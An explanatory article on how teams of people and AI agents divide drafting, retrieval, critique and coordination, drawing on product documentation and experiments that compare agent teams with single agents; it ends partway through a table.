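# Small groups of people and AI agents: assigned roles, adversarial critics and human oversight in shared workspaces

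## What does a small group of people and AI agents look like?

A small group of people and AI agents is a team in which at least one member is software that can act on the group's files, messages or accounts. The group might be writing a program, choosing a job candidate or booking a holiday house. Most people first used language models one to one, through a chatbot. By 2026 the companies that make the models were also putting them into shared channels and meetings. Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents that a whole team uses together, and Microsoft sells one that helps run meetings. A single programmer can also direct several agents at a time. How well such a group does depends partly on the model, but also on things psychologists were studying in human groups half a century ago, such as who knows what and who thinks a problem is theirs to fix.

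### How an agent works

An agent is a language model, a program trained to continue text, that runs in a loop with instructions and tools. A model without tools can only answer in words. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the company's programming agent can use tools to read code and edit files. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, gives it instructions, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results.

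*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines the loop formally. The agent begins with a history h₀ that contains only the task. At step t, it chooses an action based on its history, aₜ = π(hₜ). The environment returns an observation, oₜ = E(aₜ), and an update rule f adds the action and observation to the history, hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, aₜ, oₜ). The language model supplies the decision rule π, and the environment E is whatever the agent can act on. If a programming agent searches a folder for "pandas" and gets back "Found 5 files", that reply is added to the text it reads before deciding which file to open.

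A model's context is the text it can see when it acts. A file or message outside the context has no effect on that action, even if it is important and the agent could easily have opened it. Unlike people in an office, who overhear things, an agent has only what the harness has put in its context.

In a group, each agent usually has a role, meaning its share of the responsibilities, tools, information and authority. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) specifies five things for every agent in its experiments: the model, a written description of its responsibilities, its tools, the other agents it can contact, and any tasks it starts with. Some of these restrict an agent more reliably than others. An agent cannot use a file-editing tool that the harness withholds, but it may follow an instruction to be a sceptical reviewer well or badly, because the instruction is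 only more text in its context.

### The shared workspace

Members of a group work in a shared workspace, which consists of the files, chat, task list and tools that several of them can read or change. Agents often interact only there. In the system that Srinivasan and colleagues built, no agent sees another's reasoning or conversation, so an agent can share what it learns only through a message or a file in a common folder.

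Workspaces differ in how much order they impose. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams with a task list where each item is pending, in progress or completed. An agent cannot claim a task until the tasks it depends on are finished, and a lock stops two agents from claiming the same one. Ordinary files get less protection. Anthropic warns that two agents editing the same file will overwrite each other's work, and advises giving each agent its own files.

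Sending a message does not by itself put it in the recipient's context. In a Claude Code team, every agent has a mailbox, which is a file, and the software reports a message as "sent" once it has written the text to that file, before the recipient's model has read it. In Srinivasan and colleagues' system, an incoming message joins a queue, which the recipient checks only after finishing its current turn.

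Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent that a team shares inside the workplace chat service Slack, can also miss parts of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *How it works*, when someone calls the agent into the middle of an existing thread, it receives only a window of the messages there. It also stops reading a channel's top-level messages once about 100 have arrived since it last posted there, until somebody mentions it again. If a person deletes a reply that the agent has already read, the agent isn't notified and keeps the deleted text. People can miss the agent's updates too. On a long task it reports progress by editing a checklist, and Slack sends no notification of edits, so a thread where the agent is working can look frozen to the people waiting on it.

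Some workspaces also have shared memory, which consists of notes that outlast a single exchange. Claude Tag keeps notes for each channel. It also keeps workspace notes, which are saved from public channels and which it reads everywhere in the workspace. Anyone in a channel can save, read or correct the channel's memory by talking to the agent. Anthropic advises keeping entries short because long ones leave less room for others.

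### Four arrangements

One person can direct several agents with different roles. In a Claude Code agent team, an experimental feature that users must switch on, the session the person types in becomes the lead agent. It divides the task, starts the other agents and combines their findings. A programmer planning a tool to track "to do" comments in code might ask for one agent to consider the user's experience, another the technical design and a third to play devil's advocate. The programmer can write to any of them directly, without going through the lead. Each new agent gets an opening instruction from the lead but none of the lead's earlier conversation, so a preference that the programmer mentioned in passing may never reach it. Anthropic suggests starting with three to five agents, and recommends a single session or simpler helper agents for work whose steps depend heavily on one another.

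The arrangement also exists outside programming. *Towards AI as Colleagues* (Quan, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes a brainstorming system in which a person picks several AI "colleagues" with different professional backgrounds. One participant chose three of them to discuss karaoke in self-driving cars. After each AI reply, the person can answer, let the agents continue or call in an agent that reviews the discussion. Twenty people tried both this system and a single agent, and they rated their results with the group as better and more novel. Because people were rating their own output, the ratings are better evidence of how the arrangement feels than of how good the ideas are.

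Several people can instead share one agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes one Claude per Slack channel, which everyone in the channel can see and instruct. In the documentation's example, Jordan asks the agent what is still open before a product launch. Sam, who did not start the task, later tells it to add some vendor quotes, and it includes them in the summary it posts to the channel. The agent works under its own accounts, and an administrator decides what it can access in each channel. A person's request may therefore get further in one channel than in another, whatever that person's own permissions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag*, the agent can also use a member's personal connections for that member's own requests, once the member allows it.

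*How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) lists data analysis, support tickets and finding the causes of bugs among the everyday uses. Anthropic reported at launch that an internal version created 65% of its product team's code. Anthropic builds the agent and knows how it behaves, so it is not a typical customer, and its figure is a poor guide to what other teams can expect.

Rival products follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team builds once and uses together in ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI's accountants use one to prepare parts of the month-end accounts. The team can make such an agent ask permission before it sends an email or edits a spreadsheet. This is an approval gate, a point where an action waits until a named person or agent approves it. Microsoft offers a Channel Agent, still in public preview, which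 takes the name and icon of the channel it serves.

A group looks different when each person brings their own agent. Salesforce (2026) markets Slackbot as a "personal agent for work", and Claude Tag behaves like one in a private conversation, where it runs on the individual's own account and connections. Suppose some friends ask their separate assistants to book a house together, and one friend offers to pay more than an even share. The other friends' assistants have to learn of the offer, and the shares still have to add up to the price. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this kind of booking among other tasks. Teams of separate agents served the group less well than one agent acting for everybody, even when the agents could message one another. One of the remedies that helped was a check that made an agent read its peers' messages before committing.

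In the remaining arrangement, people make the decisions and one agent facilitates, steering the discussion without supplying the answer. Microsoft sells an agent called Facilitator for meetings in Teams, its workplace chat and video service. Given an agenda with five minutes for introductions and 25 for a product discussion, it runs a timer that everyone can see, takes notes that any participant can edit, and records decisions and open questions. It also alerts an absent colleague whose name keeps coming up. But Facilitator is also partly a shared assistant, since it will search the web, answer questions and draft documents on request.

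Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested a setup closer to the strict sense. Their agent summarised the discussion, nudged quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group agreed too quickly, without knowing which choice was correct. They tried it both as a single facilitator speaking to the whole group and as a private aide to each member.

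### Three ideas from the study of human groups

Process loss, a term from the psychologist Ivan Steiner's 1972 work, is the gap between what a group's members could achieve and what the group achieves. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports process loss in simulated teams, with language models playing the people, that worked on 38 data problems from archaeology. An agent working alone scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.69 with a simulated data analyst, 0.68 with a simulated researcher, and 0.63 with both, although the team of three talked more. The standard errors were around 0.05, so the small differences may be noise. The drop to 0.63 is harder to dismiss, and it came from adding colleagues whose assigned roles were relevant to the task.

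A hidden profile is a decision task whose right answer becomes clear only when the members pool facts that each holds privately. Research on it grew out of a 1985 finding by the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus that groups discuss what everyone already knows more readily than what only one member knows. In an experiment by Córdova and colleagues, groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. For every candidate, each person saw four facts that the others also saw and two that nobody else had, and each person's own facts favoured a different candidate. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups agreed on the right candidate, about the rate expected if they had chosen at random. On average, those 46 groups mentioned 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate. Agents with separate contexts face a similar problem when they have read different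 files, because each must decide what is worth telling the others.

Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for cases where members of a group fail to act on a problem that each would have dealt with alone. For example, a bystander in a crowd may leave an emergency to everyone else. Researchers usually trace the idea to John Darley and Bibb Latané's work of 1968. Srinivasan and colleagues apply the term to AI agents by comparing what a model does alone with what it does in a team. The pattern can appear even if the agents feel nothing. An agent told to write one part of a program does as it should when it leaves the other parts alone, but if every agent has a part, none of them may check whether the finished program is safe.

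### Why a group needs a single agent to compare with

If five agents write a better report than one agent did, the division of labour may have helped. But the five also produced far more text and had more chances to get a hard step right, and one agent with a larger budget could have had the same advantages. To separate these explanations, researchers compare the group with a single-agent baseline, in which the same model does the whole task alone with the same tools and as close to the same budget as possible.

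Giving a single agent the same token budget as a team often takes away much of the team's apparent lead. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares one agent with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts, and allows both sides the same number of thinking tokens, the word fragments a model generates while it reasons. The single agent matched or beat the teams unless something degraded its use of its context. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that when all the agents in a workflow run on one model, a single copy can, under stated conditions, play every part in turn and produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities. The single copy also tends to cost less because it doesn't have to reprocess text that the agents' contexts share. The proof doesn't cover teams that mix different models.

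The choice of tasks matters as much as the budget. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six team designs with a single agent on ten sets of test problems, all using GPT-4.1, now an old model. Five of the six scored lower overall. One of those five, ChatEval, used 4.34 times as many tokens as the single agent but beat it by 22 points on a test of following instructions. Kim and colleagues compared 260 configurations, holding tools, prompts and computing budget constant. Results ranged from 80.8% better than one agent, on financial analysis that splits neatly into parts, to 70.0% worse, on planning where each step depends on the last.

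A lone agent can also be too easy to beat, since a whole team's budget could instead pay for many separate agents, with only the best answer kept. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) makes that comparison and finds that several teams working in parallel beat both one big team and separate agents given the same budget. The method depends on a reliable way to pick the best result. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) start with a solo agent and ask where extra spending helps most. Cheap models were useful as planners but lowered the score when they wrote the code.

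The right comparison depends on the question. To learn whether a facilitator helps people decide, Córdova and colleagues compared groups of people with and without one. To learn what a set of users loses by having separate agents, Paliskara and colleagues compared those agents with a single agent that saw every request. Srinivasan and colleagues tested two versions of their single agent, one with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety, so that the effect of a reminder in a team's instructions would not be mistaken for a benefit of the team's structure.

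## How do agents divide drafting, retrieval, critique and coordination?

Developers who run several agents together must decide what each agent can see and change, and when the group should stop. They call a reusable set of these decisions a coordination pattern. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five. It recommends that most teams start with a lead agent that hands tasks to workers, and switch only where that pattern works poorly. Many working systems combine several patterns, while others need only a simple arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), most agents in production run in sequence, in parallel or in a loop with an evaluator.

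### A funding proposal as an example

Suppose three people at a small river charity are asking a foundation for money to monitor pollution. Ruth will sign the application, Tomasz keeps the budget and Ines runs the fieldwork. Their shared folder holds the foundation's call for proposals, a page of questions and answers that the foundation updates, the field reports, the budget and the draft. The call allows applicants to claim overheads, such as rent, of up to 15% of direct costs. The foundation later cut the limit to 10% in an answer on the questions page. The charity's direct costs are £70,000, so it can claim at most £7,000 in overheads, but a draft that relies on the call will claim £10,500.

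The team sets up three agents, each with its own context.

| Agent | Instruction | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Answer the question from the documents in the folder. Give the document, date and passage for each fact. If two documents disagree, report both. | Whole folder | Notes file |
| Drafting | Write the section you are asked for, using the notes and any documents supplied. Flag any figure that has no source. | Notes, budget, supplied documents, draft | Draft |
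| Critic | Check every figure and requirement against the foundation's latest documents. Quote the passage that shows each fault. Do not rewrite. | Whole folder | Nothing |

The harness can enforce the two right-hand columns but not the instructions.

### Draft and critique

The drafting agent writes a version and passes it to the critic, which either accepts it or returns it with a list of faults for the drafting agent to use in the next version. This repeats until the critic accepts a version or the agents reach a maximum number of attempts. Only the drafting agent edits the text. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, this hand-off loses less information than most because the critic needs only the draft, the criteria and the means to check them, not the draft's history.

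Suppose the drafting agent copies the 15% limit on overheads from the call. The critic opens the questions page, where answer 12, dated 4 March, sets the limit at 10%. It reports one fault, that the overheads of £10,500 exceed this limit. The drafting agent changes the figure to £7,000, and the critic accepts the second version.

The critic caught the error because its instruction named the latest documents and it could open them. If it had been told only to check that the proposal was good, Anthropic would expect it to approve whatever it received. The company reports that teams most often fail with this pattern by building the loop without defining what to check. Even a critic with clear criteria may try one or two tests, see them pass and stop, so Anthropic's sample instruction tells it to run the complete set. Ruth could similarly have the critic list every figure it checked, with the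 source, as well as the faults.

The drafting agent can't fix some faults. If the critic asks for a landowner's letter that nobody has obtained, the two agents will exchange versions for as long as the harness allows. Anthropic's sample code adds the critic's criticisms to the task after each failure and stops after three attempts. The loop could instead refer the problem to a person, or return the best version with its remaining faults marked.

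### A lead agent with workers

Here Ruth gives the whole task to a lead agent. Each worker does one task, returns a result and shuts down. The lead sees the result but not what the worker read to produce it. It also decides when the job is finished, and Anthropic warns in its documentation for agent teams that a lead may stop before every task is complete.

The overheads error can get through this arrangement even though one of the agents finds the right figure. The lead asks the retrieval agent whether the charity is eligible. The agent reads the questions page and replies that it is, and that the limit on overheads is now 10%. The lead records only the eligibility. When it later asks for the budget section, it supplies the original call, so the drafting agent uses 15%. The lead then asks the critic to check the section against the call. The critic could open the questions page, but its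 new instruction doesn't mention that page, and it accepts the section because £10,500 agrees with the call.

Anthropic describes the lead as an information bottleneck. When one worker finds something that matters to another, the lead has to recognise the connection and pass it on, and details often disappear over several hand-offs. In the proposal, the lead also wrote the critic's instruction, so one omission affected both the draft and the check on it. Ruth could have avoided this by setting the critic's instruction herself and not letting the lead narrow it.

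In the pattern Anthropic calls agent teams, workers stay active after finishing a task and keep their context for the next one. The company's example is moving a large program to a new software framework, where each worker takes one component and learns its tests and dependencies. *How Agents Manage Other Agents* (2026) attributes the spread of such arrangements to models that plan and use tools better, since pools of long-lived workers used to be too fragile. But these workers cannot easily see one another's intermediate findings, so their results may conflict when their tasks are not independent.

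A lead can also keep a formal record of progress. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes a manager agent that turns a goal into a plan, assigns the work and checks a progress ledger after each round. If the team stalls, the manager can start again with a new plan. The developer sets the limits, which in Microsoft's sample are ten rounds, three stalls and two resets.

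### A separate retrieval agent

Retrieval agents exist mainly to keep text out of other agents' contexts. In an example from Anthropic, a customer-support agent must diagnose a technical fault and look up an order. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens, nearly all irrelevant to the fault. A separate agent reads the history and returns the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Anthropic recommends using a separate retrieval agent when a lookup produces over 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task, and the developer can specify what to extract.

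However, the drafting agent cannot see what the summary left out. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a partial remedy. When the retrieved passages did not contain the answer, the answering agent replied "UPDATE CONTEXT", which set off another search. The river charity's drafting agent could do the same if it had no figure for overheads. This would not help with the 15% limit, because an agent that already has a plausible figure has no reason to ask for another. The retrieval agent's instruction therefore tells it to report disagreements between documents without being asked.

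### Peer review before acceptance

In peer review, a piece of work doesn't count as finished until another agent approves it. Srinivasan and colleagues used this method in a team of eight programming agents and a project manager. Each programming agent submitted its part to a reviewer, which requested changes as needed until it approved the work. They tried three ways of choosing the reviewer: a dedicated reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing one another, and the project manager reviewing everything.

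For the proposal, the charity might have one agent draft the work plan and another the budget, with each reviewing the other's section. If the budget covers two seasons of sampling but the work plan includes three, the agent that wrote the budget is well placed to notice, whereas a dedicated reviewer that saw only the work plan could not. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested reviewers instructed to judge each part by its effect on the whole system, because a part can be correct by itself and still do harm in combination with others.

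Software can also block an agent from marking a task complete. In Anthropic's Claude Code, users can attach a program that runs whenever an agent tries to do so, and the program can refuse and send back a reason. When a worker in planning mode sends its plan to the lead for approval, however, the software approves it on arrival without the lead reading it. A person still answers the usual permission checks on the worker's later edits and commands.

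### Group chat

In a group chat, every agent sees the full conversation. According to Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework, a coordinator picks the next speaker. Because each agent has a separate session, the coordinator then copies that speaker's reply to all the others before picking again. If the retrieval agent mentions the 10% limit, the drafting agent and the critic receive the text without a lead having to decide who needs it. But all three also receive everything else, including exchanges about field reports that are irrelevant to their work.

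The coordinator may be another agent or a few lines of code that give each member a turn in order. Microsoft (2026) argues for code in its account of Conductor, a tool that fixes the route between agents in a settings file, which developers can inspect before anything runs. An agent coordinator can adapt the order to the conversation, but its choices are harder to predict.

Code that coordinates agents can also fail, as Microsoft's samples show. One sample ends the chat when the reviewer's latest message contains the letters "approve", so "I cannot approve this" would end it too. Another is supposed to pass the turn from a researcher to a writer once the researcher says it has finished. But the code converts the message to lower case and then searches for "I have finished" with a capital I. It can never find a match, so the researcher would keep the turn indefinitely. Several other samples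 cap the number of turns, which would limit the waste.

### Turn-taking and records of sources

People in a meeting can see when someone is about to speak, and they stop when interrupted, but an agent works from a snapshot of its context and cannot notice a message that arrives while it is writing. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, considers the consequences for shared "workrooms" in which agents and operators monitor a nuclear power plant. If all the agents receive every message, several may answer the same question at once, or two may keep answering each other after the people have what they need. The paper is a design argument and reports no trial, but these problems follow fairly directly from the way agents run.

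Hildebrandt's first remedy is to control who receives a message. Broadcasting to the whole room suits questions where several independent attempts are worth some duplication. When order matters or an operator needs to set the pace, the message should go to one named agent while the others stay idle. For high-stakes analysis, a script can fix the phases in advance. For example, a review of an unexpected change in the plant might confirm the signal, find the relevant procedures, and then compare explanations. After each turn, a small evaluator outside the main conversation judges whether the phase is complete and who should speak next.

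An agent with nothing to add should send a "pass" message with a reason, such as that another agent has already answered or the question is outside its role. The system logs the pass without waking anyone. Without passes, an operator cannot distinguish an agent that checked and had no objection from one that timed out. Hildebrandt therefore recommends writing roles as operating instructions that include when to stay silent. The sample instruction for a critic is to raise short, specific objections tied to evidence, and to pass when the evidence supports the conclusion well enough for its purpose.

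Hildebrandt also wants every tool result to carry its source, the time, the query and the scope of the search. In the charity's workspace, Ruth might ask only the retrieval agent for the current limit on overheads. A complete reply would give 10%, cite answer 12 on the questions page, and add that the agent searched all the foundation's documents for "overheads" at 10:14 on 9 March. If the foundation changes the page on 12 March, readers can see that the reply predates the change. The record shows only what the foundation published, not that Tomasz has classified the charity's costs correctly.

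### Shared task lists, notes and message channels

Agents that share a task list, like the one in Claude Code, coordinate partly through the status of each task. For the proposal, "draft the budget" would stay blocked until "find the rules on costs" was marked complete. According to Anthropic, agents sometimes fail to mark a finished task as completed, which leaves the tasks that depend on it blocked.

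Unlike a task list, shared notes record what the agents have found. In the pattern Anthropic calls shared state, the group has no lead. Someone puts a question or data into a common store, and the agents read it, investigate and write back what they find. The retrieval agent would put the 10% limit in the notes, and the drafting agent would find it there if it read them before writing the budget, so no lead would have to notice that the limit affects the budget. The group also keeps working if one agent fails.

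When nobody directs the work, two agents may follow the same lead. Agents can also get stuck in a loop, with the critic commenting on a note, the retrieval agent answering and the critic responding to the answer. File locks prevent simultaneous edits but not these loops, so Anthropic advises setting a stopping rule from the start. The group might stop at a time limit, after a set number of rounds without new findings, or when an agent assigned to judge the notes finds them sufficient.

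Larger groups sometimes use a message bus, a channel in which agents subscribe to topics and a router delivers matching messages. Anthropic's example is a security system in which one agent sorts incoming alerts and others investigate particular kinds of alert. A developer can add another investigator without changing the existing agents' connections. If the router misfiles an alert, the alert may go unanswered without the system crashing. A group of three people and three agents has little need for a message bus.

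### How magelab sets up a group

Many of these patterns differ only in a few settings, which a test harness makes easy to vary. Srinivasan and colleagues released magelab, the harness behind their experiments, which uses a single file to set each agent's model, role, tools, permitted contacts and first task separately. For the proposal, the file could withhold editing tools from the critic and give it a stronger model than the others. It could also let the drafting agent contact the other two, and give a first task only to the retrieval agent. Changing the permitted contacts would give the same three agents a central lead or let them all write to one another.

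The agents run in response to events. An event is either a new task or a message, and each agent has a queue of them. At the start, magelab puts the first task in the retrieval agent's queue, which wakes it. If the retrieval agent then searches the folder and messages the drafting agent, the message enters the drafting agent's queue and wakes it. When the model has no more actions to request, the agent goes back to its queue and sleeps if the queue is empty.

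Agents can run at the same time or take turns in fixed rounds. A run ends when every queue is empty, when a time limit expires or, if agents take turns, after a set number of rounds. Empty queues mean only that no agent has anything to act on. If the drafting agent finishes the budget without messaging the critic, the critic never starts, and the run ends with an unchecked draft.

In the basic programming team, the project manager split the job into eight parts and could read the shared folder but not write to it. The programmers could edit files but had no way to message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues organized their agents differently to write consulting proposals, a task close to the charity's. Agents exchanged ideas in one-to-one messages over several rounds, and after each round a single "communications director" agent updated the text. Because only one agent writes, agents can't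 overwrite each other's work, but an idea reaches the proposal only if that agent includes it.

### Where the patterns came from

Research systems from 2023 and 2024 already had most of these parts. Wu and colleagues designed AutoGen so that models, tools and people could all send and receive messages in the same conversation. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) imitated a software company with five roles, from product manager to quality tester. Its agents shared structured documents, such as requirements and designs, through a common pool. Each agent subscribed to the documents its role needed and began only when they had all arrived. The engineer agent also ran its own code and retried up to three times. ChatDev, which Chen Qian and colleagues presented in 2024, also divided software work among roles, but its agents communicated through dialogue. Hong and colleagues thought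 free conversation wasted effort and distorted information, as in a game of telephone. AgentVerse, also from 2023, was a platform for running groups of agents in varied settings and studying their behaviour. According to *Multi-Agent Systems & Frameworks*, that behaviour included groupthink as well as useful division of labour.

Current systems still use AutoGen's design, in which a coordinator picks a speaker and broadcasts the reply, and Microsoft's manager agent is derived from Magentic-One, a system built with AutoGen. Subscriptions, tasks that wait for other tasks and limits on retries are also common. Organizing agents like company departments has held up less well. When Anthropic tried a team with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. The company now advises dividing a job by the information each part requires,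 so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. By that standard, the charity has good reason to use separate agents for retrieval, which reduces a lot of reading to a few facts, and for a final check against fixed criteria. It has less reason to give the work plan and the budget to different agents, since almost any change to one affects the other.

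## Do assigned roles make a group better than one agent?

Assigning a role can change an agent's persona, information, tools or authority, and these changes affect its work differently. If the river charity tells its critic that it is a grants officer with thirty years' experience, the critic gains a persona but keeps the same model, files and permissions. Showing the critic the foundation's questions page changes its information, and adding a program that recalculates the budget changes its tools. The charity could also give the critic authority, for example by holding back the application until the critic approves it.

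In experiments, giving agents personas has done little to improve accuracy. Giving each agent separate information and tools sometimes helps, though a single agent could often have had all of them. Once there is a group, authority matters because who has it can determine whether a good objection changes the work.

### Personas and leaders

A persona has to make agents differ even though they usually run on the same model. Marcu (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Human-LLM Multiagent Systems*, notes that agents with the same training and reasoning strategies tend to reinforce one another's errors. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 18 of 30 agents building a game independently gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

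*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) compared teams of agents with assigned personas to matched teams without them. Each persona had a gender, an age group, an ethnicity and a type of occupation. The teams answered questions about common sense and social situations, and judged whether posts contained hate speech. On average, personas lowered accuracy by 1.35 percentage points in flat teams and 0.3 points in hierarchical ones. These losses are small, and the personas had little to do with the questions, so a relevant professional background might do better. The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

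The researchers used GPT-4o to judge the conversations, and it nevertheless gave flat teams higher marks when they had personas, including for reasoning. A discussion among varied characters can apparently look better than the answers it produces. GPT-4o's marks correlated only moderately with those of human raters (0.42).

The same experiments compared two ways of sharing authority. In a flat team, three, five or seven agents answered separately, revised their answers after reading the others', and then voted. In a hierarchical team, a leader gave each agent tailored instructions, read the replies and made the decision, and could overrule the majority. Flat teams did better in 15 of 16 pairings of model and task, but the difference was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks. Part of the flat teams' advantage may come from voting, since a majority vote over several attempts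 can beat one attempt even without discussion. The comparison did not include a single agent, so it cannot show whether either kind of team does better than one agent.

### One agent playing every part

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* proved that one model can reproduce a team's transcripts under certain conditions, and also tested the idea. The researchers took workflows that a program called AFlow had designed, with roles such as reviewer, and ran each in two ways. In one, every role was a separate agent. In the other, a single agent received each role's instructions in turn within one conversation. All scores below are percentages for GPT-4o mini.

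| Test | One direct answer | Workflow with separate agents | Same workflow, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.1 | 90.1 | 91.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 72.6 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.0 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.3 | 55.6 | 53.8 |
| HotpotQA (linking facts) | 71.1 | 72.1 | 68.4 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 66.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 |

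The workflows usually beat a direct answer, by 17 points on DROP for example, and most of that gain remained when one agent did every step. The gain came mainly from the sequence of steps, such as drafting and then reviewing. HotpotQA was the exception, where using a single agent lowered the score by 3.7 points, to below that of a direct answer. But workflows from OneFlow, a program designed with single agents in mind, scored 73.5 on HotpotQA whether one agent or several carried them out.

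*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* also reports large savings from using one agent, but the GPT-4o mini figures are estimates that assume ideal reuse of text the model has already processed. When the researchers timed a smaller open model, the AFlow workflow took 53.5 seconds with one agent and 55.0 with several. The experiment also leaves out the possibility that a separate reviewer might be harder to persuade if it had not seen the writer's reasoning. The single agent's reviewer has always seen that reasoning because everything stays in one conversation.

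### Adding colleagues to an archaeology task

The archaeology study by Kotalwar and colleagues, which found process loss when an agent gained collaborators, also tested giving those collaborators authority. Across 1,482 sessions, 13 set-ups each attempted 38 tasks three times. In each task, a team receives data files and a question, and must submit a hypothesis that answers the question. A language model then scores the hypothesis.

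Each team had one agent and up to two simulated people, all running on DeepSeek V3.2. The simulated data analyst had private instructions to match the question's terms to columns in the data and to check the numbers. The simulated researcher had instructions to watch the wording, such as the difference between a first and a second decrease, and to ask whether the evidence supported the answer. Neither had data that the agent lacked, and each could see only their own past actions, while the agent could see the whole team's.

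Adding both collaborators lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.63. A second model rated how well the evidence in the session supported the hypothesis, and its score was also lower for the team of three (0.19) than for the agent alone (0.28).

The researchers then added two kinds of structure. First, the team agreed on a written map of expertise before starting work. It recorded who knew what, whom to trust on which matters, how to divide the work and what evidence the answer needed. Second, certain actions, such as editing the hypothesis, each needed approval from a particular member. In the full version, the team used its map to decide which actions needed approval and from whom.

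| Team | No added structure | Map only | Gates only | Map and gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and analyst | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The team of three scored below the single agent's 0.71 with only the map or only the gates, but reached 0.76 with both. Kotalwar and colleagues suggest that the two complement each other because the map helps the team choose suitable approvers and the gates make their approval count. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the map's effect. In the gates-only version, the researchers assigned approvers by type of action, whereas in the full version the team had a map and chose the approvers itself.

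One task was to find the century in which house sizes and the number of daggers fell significantly together for the second time. In the team without structure, both collaborators took part, and one suggestion was to use a rolling window, which measures change over a moving span of time. The agent misapplied it and wrote the result into the hypothesis before anyone had checked that the method fitted the question. In the team with the map and gates, the analyst first matched the question's terms to the data and the researcher checked the set-up. The agent then calculated the candidate dates. It edited the hypothesis only after the analyst had validated the evidence and the researcher had compared the answer with the question.

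A second task, about the first peak in copper, shows more clearly what authority adds. Without gates, the analyst rightly asked for broader evidence but could not hold up the edit, and the agent put the peak in the 9th century BCE. The benchmark's answer is the 35th century BCE. These are selected examples, so they show how a gate can help but not how often it does.

The averages have standard errors of between 0.05 and 0.07. If the errors were independent, the difference between 0.76 and 0.71 would have a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the difference itself. The improvement from 0.63 to 0.76 is about 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold of two. Every set-up attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might be more precise, but the paper gives only separate averages. The 0.76 is also the best of 12 team results, so it is likely to be high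 partly by chance. Even this team's hypotheses had less support from the evidence than the single agent's, at 0.23 against 0.28. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that structure repairs a badly coordinated team, but weak evidence that the repaired team beats one agent.

The result could also change in either direction if real people replaced the simulated ones. A real archaeologist may know things that the model does not, which would make a collaborator more valuable. But the structured team of three exchanged 18 messages per session, three times as many as without structure, and real colleagues might lose patience or approve edits without reading them.

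### Real people with several AI colleagues

Quan et al. compared brainstorming with a group of AI "colleagues" to brainstorming with ordinary ChatGPT, both running on GPT-4o. On average, users rated their own results 5.95 out of 7 with the group and 4.97 with ChatGPT. But when GPT-5 scored the conversations for originality on a five-point scale, the group averaged 3.78 and ChatGPT 3.59, which was not a statistically significant difference. Quan et al. did not check GPT-5's scores against human judges, so these scores, like the users' ratings, are not conclusive evidence of whether the group was better.

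The colleagues did change how people behaved. Users wrote an average of 105 words, against 51, and their sessions lasted 12.9 minutes instead of 9.8. They also developed more lines of thought. Several said that ChatGPT's long first answer felt finished, while the colleagues offered a point or two at a time and left room to join in. Some found the colleagues' professional identities limiting. One participant with a narrow question about machine learning wanted specialists within that field rather than a wider range of occupations.

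It is hard to say how much of this came from the roles. The group system also had a facilitator, buttons for switching between exploring and focusing, and shorter replies, any of which could have kept people talking. A fairer test would keep these features and remove only the professional identities.

### Work that splits and work that does not

A team can do much better than one agent when its roles divide the job into separable parts. Kim and colleagues found their largest gain in financial analysis, where one agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings, a third looked at operations, and a lead combined their findings. The team's average score was 0.63, compared with 0.35 for one agent.

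The same arrangement did badly at crafting objects in Minecraft. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. The team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among different agents, although looking up the recipe took no time and everyone could already see the inventory. Two of the three roles were unnecessary, and their messages used up tokens the team needed for planning. The average score fell from 0.57 for a single agent to 0.28 for a team with a lead agent.

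Across all six sets of tasks, using a team changed results by an average of −0.3%. Kim and colleagues also compared four team structures, whose overall success rates show what coordination contributed.

| Arrangement | Success rate |
|---|---|
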